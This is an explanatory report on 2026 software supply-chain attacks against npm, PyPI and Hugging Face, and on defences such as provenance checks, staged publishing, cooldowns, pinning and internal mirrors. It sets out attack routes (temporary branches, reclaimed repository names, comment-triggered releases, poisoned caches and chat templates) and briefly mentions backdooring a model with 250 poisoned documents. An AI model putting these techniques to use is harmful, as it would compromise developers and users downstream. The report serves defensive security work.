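On GitHub, a project can work towards SLSA Level 3 by building its releases with a shared workflow instead of writing its own. According to SLSA, this moves users' trust from each developer to whoever controls the shared workflow.

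### What the failed release jobs revealed

Both TanStack release jobs that published malicious packages failed when the project's tests broke. SLSA points out that standard provenance-checking tools don't test whether a job succeeded, and that an alert for packages published during failed jobs would have revealed the attack within minutes.

TanStack had no such alert. devtake quotes its post-mortem as saying, "We need monitoring on our own publishes."

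SLSA's estimate that an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours seems optimistic. An alert to TanStack alone would have saved at most the half hour before outsiders reported the attack, because most of the delay came from waiting for npm to remove the packages. A registry that automatically suspended packages published by failed jobs could have saved much more, but a more careful attacker would avoid breaking the tests.

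SLSA also describes rebuilders, independent parties who build a package again from the same source on their own systems. A rebuilder would not have used TanStack's poisoned cache, so its package would have differed from the malicious one. Such a difference is evidence of tampering only if honest builds produce identical files, and builds of LiteLLM's container images did not.

### Valid attestations from a throwaway branch

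On 1 June 2026, attackers used a maintainer's compromised GitHub account to publish more than 30 malicious Red Hat packages on npm. Investigators have not confirmed how the attackers got into the account. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains how the attackers avoided the controls on the project's main branch.

Red Hat's main branch accepted changes only after review. The attackers instead created temporary branches, some lasting only seconds, and added a fake release workflow with the same filename as the real one. npm checked the repository and the filename but not the branch, so it accepted the releases.

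The packages' attestations were valid and accurately recorded the temporary branches. Anyone who checked only whether the packages came from Red Hat's repository would have accepted them, but a rule that releases must come from the main branch would have rejected them.

Maintainers can have GitHub limit publishing to approved branches through a setting called an environment. They also have to name the environment when registering with npm. BoostSecurity infers that at least one of the affected projects had not done this, because releases from arbitrary branches succeeded, but it could not see the project's npm settings.

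BoostSecurity quotes security researcher Adnan Khan as saying that trusted publishing "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token". A PAT is a personal access token. This description fits the Red Hat case, where a GitHub credential was enough to publish. It is less accurate for a project that limits releases to a protected branch, because someone with a stolen token must also get a change past a reviewer or find a way to remove the protection.

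The attestations also helped investigators. npm deleted the malicious versions, but Sigstore's log still shows which branch and commit produced them.

### Releases started by a stranger's comment

On 28 August 2026, a worm reached @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen, a package with about 671,000 downloads a month. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* reports that the attacker published ten malicious versions without stealing any npm credentials. The project's release job started when someone posted a certain comment on a proposed change, without checking whether the commenter was a maintainer. It then ran the commenter's code with permission to publish.

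Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* confirms that the trojanized release had valid npm provenance. The worm could also republish itself on RubyGems and PyPI, so a fault in one project's npm release job put users of other registries at risk.

In September, CloudSEK linked another campaign to a compromised npm package with valid provenance, according to *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026).

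npm has since stopped accepting trusted publishing from jobs that a comment starts. It already refused jobs that used the risky setting behind the TanStack attack. That refusal would not have saved TanStack, because the risky job only altered the cache, and an ordinary release job did the publishing.

### Requiring a person to approve the release

npm also offers staged publishing, which holds a release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. The pipeline's identity token can submit a release but cannot approve it. BoostSecurity thinks this would have stopped the automated Red Hat releases. It could also have held back the TanStack versions if the project had allowed its pipeline only to stage them.

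Since 3 September 2026, new trusted publishing registrations have allowed staging automatically, and maintainers choose whether to allow direct publishing too. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) adds that maintainers can approve a staged package only after npm has scanned it for malware.

A maintainer who expects a routine release may still approve a malicious one, particularly if the source code on GitHub looks clean. Unless the project also disallows ordinary tokens, a thief may be able to publish with one and skip the staging step.

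### The npm flaw that trusted abandoned names

In October 2026, the security company Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in how npm identified repositories. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) quotes the company's findings. GitHub gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm checked only the repository's name until a package's first successful release from that repository.

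This allowed a takeover if a maintainer had registered a repository for trusted publishing but never released from it:

1. The maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, and its old name became available.
2. A stranger created a new repository with that name and a workflow with the registered filename.
3. GitHub issued a genuine identity token for the stranger's repository.
4. npm recognised the name and let the stranger publish the maintainer's package.

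The weakness resembles the reuse of abandoned names on Hugging Face, but here the attacker would gain the right to publish under the package's current name, so the attack could affect users even if they weren't requesting an old or forgotten package.

Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). Bloom demonstrated the full attack on a package and repositories it controlled. The test release had a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository, so comparing that name with the registered one would not have exposed the takeover. It is unknown whether any criminals used the flaw.

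GitHub already blocks the reuse of some popular repository names, and Bloom says its count excludes them. BoostSecurity notes that the wider problem of recycled names in GitHub's identity tokens had been public since February 2025.

Bloom reported the npm flaw on 6 June 2026. GitHub confirmed it three days later and announced a fix on 2 October. A new registration now expires unless the maintainer publishes through it within 48 hours, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent number. An abandoned registration can no longer be exploited for months, although someone else could still take over a name during those 48 hours.

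Bloom argues that AI coding agents increase the danger because they install packages without a developer reviewing each one. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 350 packages a month on some developers' machines. Bloom also blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the packages open to takeover, though it had not necessarily been poisoned.

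The attacks and Bloom's test would each have required a different check:

| Release | Its attestation | What could have revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| axios 1.14.1 | Missing | Comparing it with the evidence for earlier releases |
| Red Hat packages | Valid, but from a temporary branch | Requiring an approved branch |
| TanStack packages | Valid, with the expected repository, workflow and branch | Noticing that the release job failed, or rebuilding the package independently |
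| Bloom's test package | Valid, from a new repository under an old name | Checking the repository's permanent number |

### Why a deceived maintainer's signature is valid

To verify a signature, a computer needs only the public key, the signed data and the signature:

Verify(public key, data, signature) = valid or invalid

A signature is valid if the matching private key signed exactly the data being checked. The check gives the same result whether the maintainer signed willingly, under a false pretext, or without knowing that the release contained malware. An attacker who steals the key, or uses it through a trojan on the maintainer's computer, also produces a valid signature.

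Provenance can confirm the right person's identity on a malicious release when an attacker takes over a maintainer's GitHub account and publishes through the project's pipeline, as the Red Hat case showed. The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland makes this argument using the axios attack, which is a poor example because the malicious release had no attestation.

In the XZ Utils attack, Jia Tan had gained the right to publish releases, so a signature made with Jia Tan's key would have correctly identified the project's authorised publisher. A rule that accepted any authorised maintainer's signature would have allowed the backdoored release. Requiring another maintainer to also sign would have given the project another chance to notice the backdoor.

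### What signing would add to a model

OpenSSF published a specification for signing AI models in 2025. It allows one signature to cover a list of digests for all the files in a model:

signature = Sign(private key, *H*(weights), *H*(tokenizer), *H*(chat template), …)

If an attacker altered the tokenizer or chat template, a signature on the weights alone would still be valid, but a signature covering all the model's files would not match the altered ones.

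A signature is most useful when developers want to move from one exact revision of a model to a newer one, because they can check whether the same publisher approved the new revision. This works only if the developer knows which key to expect and the software that loads the model rejects files that fail the check.

Suppose a company expects a signature from a particular laboratory and checks it before loading the model:

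| Attack | Would the check stop it? |
|---|---|
| A thief changes the model with a stolen upload token. | Yes, if the thief does not also have the signing key. |
| An impostor publishes a copy under a similar name. | Yes, because the impostor cannot produce the laboratory's signature. |
| A stranger takes over the model's abandoned name. | Yes, for the same reason. |
| An attacker plants a backdoor before the laboratory signs the model. | No. |
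| An attacker deceives the laboratory into signing an altered model. | No. |

If the company accepted a valid signature from anyone, the impostor and the stranger could pass the check by signing their models with their own keys. The check would also do little against a stolen upload token if the laboratory's pipeline stored the signing key with it, since the thief could take both.

Hugging Face's "Verified" mark on a signed change gives weaker protection than this, because someone who controls the author's account could presumably add another key to the profile. A laboratory could make impersonation harder by also publishing its key on its own website, so users would not have to rely on the registry to identify it.

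Further training changes the weights, so the original signature no longer matches them. The company that trained the new version has to sign it, and users then rely on that company to have checked the original. A provenance attestation could also record the starting model and the exact training data. This would help investigators find every model trained on a poisoned dataset, but someone would first have to discover that the dataset was poisoned. In the study where 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a correct digest of the dataset would have covered those documents too.

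## Delays, pinned versions and isolation

A deceived maintainer can publish a malicious release with a valid signature, so users also need protection that doesn't depend on the publisher. They can wait before installing a new release, keep the exact files they already use, and limit what a component can reach when it runs.

### How long the wait has to be

A release cooldown works if someone finds the malicious version and the registry removes it before the wait ends. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend at least 24 hours, and PyPI uses three days as its example. Either wait would have kept out the malicious axios versions, which npm removed in just under three hours, and the malicious TanStack packages, which outsiders reported within about half an hour and npm removed some hours later. Neither would have kept out the XZ Utils backdoor, which went unnoticed for 35 days.

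Both waits are also longer than the LiteLLM attack of March 2026. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI counted 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, during which users downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, because PyPI carried out the quarantine. If its count starts with the first upload at 10:39 UTC, the packages were still available when the attackers closed the warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 12:49. Closing it may have exposed more people than LiteLLM's timeline suggests.

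Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 that used stolen credentials. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. Apart from one release whose removal time is unknown, none stayed online longer than two and a half days, so a three-day wait should have worked as well as a seven-day one. But the sample contains only discovered attacks, and it leaves out slow ones like XZ.

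GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced that, from 14 July 2026, Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates to a project's libraries, would by default wait three days before proposing a new release. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* supports the delay with a review of 21 incidents, but warns that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. The warning about build systems is too pessimistic. TanStack's malicious versions came from a compromised build system, but researchers found them quickly enough that a cooldown would have protected users.

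Attackers can respond by delaying their malware too. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) notes that malware takes longer to discover if it doesn't run during installation. Datadog found that half of the organisations it studied still used at least one library within a day of its release.

### Where the wait applies

Dependabot delays only the updates it proposes. A developer who installs a library by hand, or a pipeline that requests the latest version, can still receive a release published a minute earlier. OpenAI's signing job downloaded axios this way, without a cooldown.

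Developers can close this gap by setting the wait in the installer itself. PyPI recommends setting it for the whole computer so it covers every project. npm has had such a setting since February 2026, but it is off by default, according to blog.stephane-robert.info. pnpm has waited 24 hours by default since April.

pnpm's default has an exception. Santos-Grueiro explains that if no version matching the request is old enough, pnpm installs a newer one anyway. In recent versions, a developer who sets the wait explicitly gets a strict rule without this exception. Vanderlee and Carrera add that some older installers ignore the setting without any warning.

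### Whether anyone finds the malware if everyone waits

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (April 2026), the programmer Cal Paterson argues that people who wait before installing new releases are using everyone else as unpaid testers. He accepts that a cooldown helps the person who uses it but doubts that it can work for everyone. If attacks are discovered when the first victims raise the alarm, and everyone waits three days, the first victims will be hit on the fourth day.

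William Woodruff, whose November 2025 article helped popularise cooldowns, replied that security companies look for malware in new releases whether or not anyone has installed them. These companies have a financial reason to find it first. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) also reports Woodruff's view that some people will always want new versions immediately.

The evidence mostly supports Woodruff. Aikido's scanning caught the chalk and debug attack within minutes. Woodruff also said, in a discussion on the site Lobsters about Paterson's article, that scanners found the March LiteLLM attack. But Trend Micro attributes that discovery to a programming mistake, which made the malware start endless copies of itself until it crashed a victim's machine. Without the mistake, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

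Santos-Grueiro therefore measured removal times when victims were still helping to find malware. If nearly everyone waited before installing new releases, some malicious ones would probably stay online longer. Varying the wait from user to user would reduce this problem, since people who wait one day would encounter an undetected attack before those who wait seven.

Paterson instead proposes an upload queue, in which the registry holds each release for a few days before publishing it. Scanners and volunteers could examine the release in the meantime, and the registry could notify the project's maintainers of it. At axios, such a notice could have alerted the other maintainers before anyone installed the trojan. The queue would also protect people who have never heard of cooldowns. Debian already holds packages for 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing version.

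Woodruff agreed that a queue would be better but thought it would be hard to introduce now that developers expect instant publication. A reader of Brockmeier's article said that with a queue, someone who maintains several libraries that depend on each other might have to wait for each one in turn before using a new feature.

### The cost of a late security fix

A cooldown also delays repairs, which gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw that a published fix has revealed. The danger depends on how quickly they reach vulnerable systems. If they attack a share *q* of them each day, the chance that a given system is hit during a wait of *n* days is:

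*P*(attacked while waiting) = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If attackers reach 1% of systems a day, waiting three days to install an update carries a risk of about 3%, and waiting seven days about 7%. If they reach half of the remaining systems each day, waiting three days carries a risk of almost 88%. Using the same wait for every kind of update is therefore a poor rule.

Dependabot proposes security updates without waiting for the cooldown, and PyPI advises developers to combine a cooldown with a tool that looks for known flaws. This exception could let attackers avoid the wait by passing off a malicious release as an urgent fix. Brockmeier's readers disagreed about how likely this is. One pointed out that anyone can file a vulnerability report, and another replied that attackers might not want the attention a report brings.

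### How many projects use a cooldown

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,462 active projects with a working Dependabot configuration, drawn from the 10,000 GitHub projects with the most stars (a kind of public bookmark). It tracks their settings from July 2025, when the cooldown option appeared, to the end of April 2026.

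Only 135 of these projects (9.2%) adopted a cooldown, and none of them abandoned it completely. Adoption rose most in March and April 2026, and Tanaka and colleagues think the axios attack may have prompted some of that increase.

The adopters had 251 separate settings, because a project can configure its npm packages, Python packages and so on separately. Of these settings, 97.2% used one general delay, and 64.3% of those delays were seven days. All six later increases were from three or four days to seven. A few projects exempted cryptographic libraries or their own organisation's packages.

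Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases where Tanaka and colleagues could identify one. In 43 cases, the project was responding to a warning from a program that checks settings for security problems. One project they excluded had entered the wrong name for the setting, so its cooldown had no effect.

The study covers popular projects that use Dependabot. It does not count waits set in installers or measure whether the cooldowns prevented infections. But about nine in ten of these projects had never chosen a wait, which suggests that GitHub's new default matters more than the option did.

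### What each kind of pin fixes in place

Pinning an exact version makes it much less likely that an installation falls within a short attack. If someone installs the latest version at regular intervals, the chance is roughly:

chance = length of the attack / time between updates

The LiteLLM malware was available for two and a half hours, by PyPI's measurement. A project that updated LiteLLM once a month had about a 0.3% chance of doing so in that time. A pipeline that fetched the latest version once a day had about a 10% chance, and one that fetched it every hour was certain to receive the malware.

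| What the developer pins | What it fixes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A library's version number | The release that the installer requests | The libraries it depends on, and files added to the release |
| A lock file with fingerprints | The exact files of every library in the project | Anything a developer installs outside the project |
| An image's digest | Every file in the image | Anything the program downloads after it starts |
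| A build step's exact revision | The step's own code | Tools that the step downloads, such as a scanner |
| A model's exact revision | The weights, tokenizer, chat template and scripts in the repository | A backdoor that the revision already contains |

A lock file records each package's fingerprint as well as its version number. PyPI warns that Python's common "pip freeze" command records only names and versions. If a pinned release is malicious, every later installation will also use it. *Your AI Gateway Got Owned* (2026) therefore recommends recording the fingerprint of a file that someone has checked.

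Pinning a model to a specific revision can protect users from later changes to it. When chat templates were poisoned in November 2026, someone who had pinned one of the Mir2k models before the attacker changed its template would have kept the clean template, though the trojan would still have been in the file.

Pins and cooldowns work best together. The pin prevents unexpected changes, and the cooldown makes the next planned update less likely to pick up a new malicious release.

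### What PyPI's 14-day rule would have stopped

PyPI has prevented publishers from replacing a file since *Closing the Delete File + Re-upload File Loophole* (Stufft, 2015) announced that nobody could use the same filename twice. Publishers could still add files to existing releases. A release often includes separate files for different operating systems and Python versions, and the installer chooses the best match. An attacker with a stolen token could have chosen a release that was years old and added a malicious file that suited many computers. Users who had pinned only the version number could then have received it.

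In July 2026, PyPI began to reject new files for releases older than 14 days. The rule would not have blocked the LiteLLM attackers, who published new versions (1.82.7 and 1.82.8 in March and 1.107.0 in October). Vanderlee and Carrera describe the poisoning of old releases as "observed in the LiteLLM and Telnyx compromises", which is wrong for LiteLLM. PyPI knows of no case of an old release being poisoned, and the March attacks only revived a discussion that had begun in January 2024.

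The rule still closes a real gap, with modest disruption to projects. According to *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, 1,295 projects had added files at least 14 days after a release made since the start of 2025. Many did so to support a new version of Python, and they can now publish a new release instead. Among the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 had added support for Python 3.14 that late.

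An attacker can still add a file during the first 14 days. PyPI also tells users not to rely on the rule yet, because it has not formally defined when a release closes.

### What npm 12 stops during installation

npm 12 came out in July 2026. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) lists three things that npm no longer does without permission. It doesn't run a library's install scripts, fetch libraries directly from Git repositories, or fetch them from other web addresses.

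Developers can approve the scripts they need. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that a command lists the packages with scripts awaiting approval, and npm saves the developer's choices in a file that the team can share. The new default also blocks the automatic compilation that npm used to run on some packages if they contained a certain build file, even without an install script. Attackers had begun to exploit this behaviour.

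When npm skips a script, it shows a warning and finishes the installation. A package that needs compiling then fails later, when the program tries to load it (Gooding, 2026, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*). Teams may then approve scripts quickly to get their programs working. npm shows which command each script runs, but not what that command does.

This default would have stopped the axios attack. The trojan arrived through the install script of plain-crypto-js, and nothing else would have started it because the attackers had left axios's own code unchanged. The TanStack attack also ran during installation, according to the security company Corgea. The default would not have stopped the attacks on chalk and debug, whose malicious code ran when an application used the packages, or on LiteLLM, a Python library. It also doesn't protect users who have already approved the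 hijacked package's scripts.

npm has also restricted tokens that skip the second login factor. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) announced on 31 July that such a token can no longer add a maintainer or create more tokens. A thief can still publish with one until about January 2027, when GitHub plans to end that too.

GitHub reports that since June, npm has also blocked changes by high-impact accounts for 72 hours after someone changes the account's email address. The axios attackers changed Saayman's address. Under this rule, they would have had to leave the address unchanged or wait three days, which might have given him time to notice.

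### Limits on runners and outgoing traffic

Single-use runners prevent malware from remaining on the machine for the next job, but a shared cache can still carry malicious files into that job, as happened at TanStack. In June 2026 GitHub restricted less trusted jobs' ability to change caches that other jobs use, which closes the route the TanStack attacker took.

A company can also let each runner connect only to a list of approved addresses. The Trivy attackers sent stolen secrets to a misspelled version of Aqua's address, and the attackers who took over LiteLLM's releases in October used litellm.dev. A person reading the logs could easily overlook either address, but a firewall that allows only exact matches would block both.

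The list has to include the services a job needs, and malware can misuse those. The malicious scripts found by JFrog posted stolen keys to Hugging Face, which a company working with models would probably allow. A release job has to reach npm, so a worm in that job could still publish. The limit is therefore most effective for tests and scans, which need few addresses and no publishing rights. GitHub is testing a firewall for its own runners, but so far it only records outgoing traffic and cannot block it.

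### An internal mirror of approved components

A company can set up its own registry mirror and have every computer download from it. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend that the mirror hold new packages and images for a time before releasing them to employees. The mirror then works like Paterson's upload queue, but for one company. The delay also applies when a developer runs a quick installation command outside any project, which Paterson describes as an easy way to bypass a cooldown by accident.

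For models, the mirror can hold the exact approved revisions, including their tokenizers and chat templates. Later changes on Hugging Face, or a stranger's takeover of an abandoned name, would then not reach the company's programs. A reviewer could also have caught the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter before approving it, but only by noticing that the namespace was Open-OSS instead of openai.

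The mirror has to be the only route to outside components, because an installer with the wrong settings will bypass it if computers can still reach the public registries. The company also needs a fast way to let in urgent fixes and to remove a component that turns out to be malicious.

### The controls against the main incidents

The table rates each control for a company that used the affected component and had the control on every machine involved. It assumes that the company had pinned exact files before the attack, and that its mirror held every type of component for three days before someone approved it. The ratings are judgments based on the incident reports, since nobody has rerun these attacks with the controls in place. For XZ, limiting outgoing traffic has no effect because the backdoor waited for the attackers to connect.

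| Incident | Three-day cooldown | Exact pin | npm 12's script default | Limit on outgoing traffic | Internal mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils, 2024 | No effect | Would have limited it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| chalk and debug, September 2025 | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it | No effect | No effect | Would have stopped it |
| Trivy's moved tags, March 2026 | No effect | Would have stopped it | No effect | Would have limited it | Would have stopped it |
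| LiteLLM packages, March 2026 | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it | No effect | Would have limited it | Would have stopped it |
| axios, March 2026 | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it |
| False Privacy Filter, May 2026 | No effect | No effect | No effect | Would have limited it | Would have limited it |
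| TanStack, May 2026 | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it | Would have limited it | Would have stopped it |
| LiteLLM images, October 2026 | No effect | Would have stopped it | No effect | Would have limited it | Would have stopped it |
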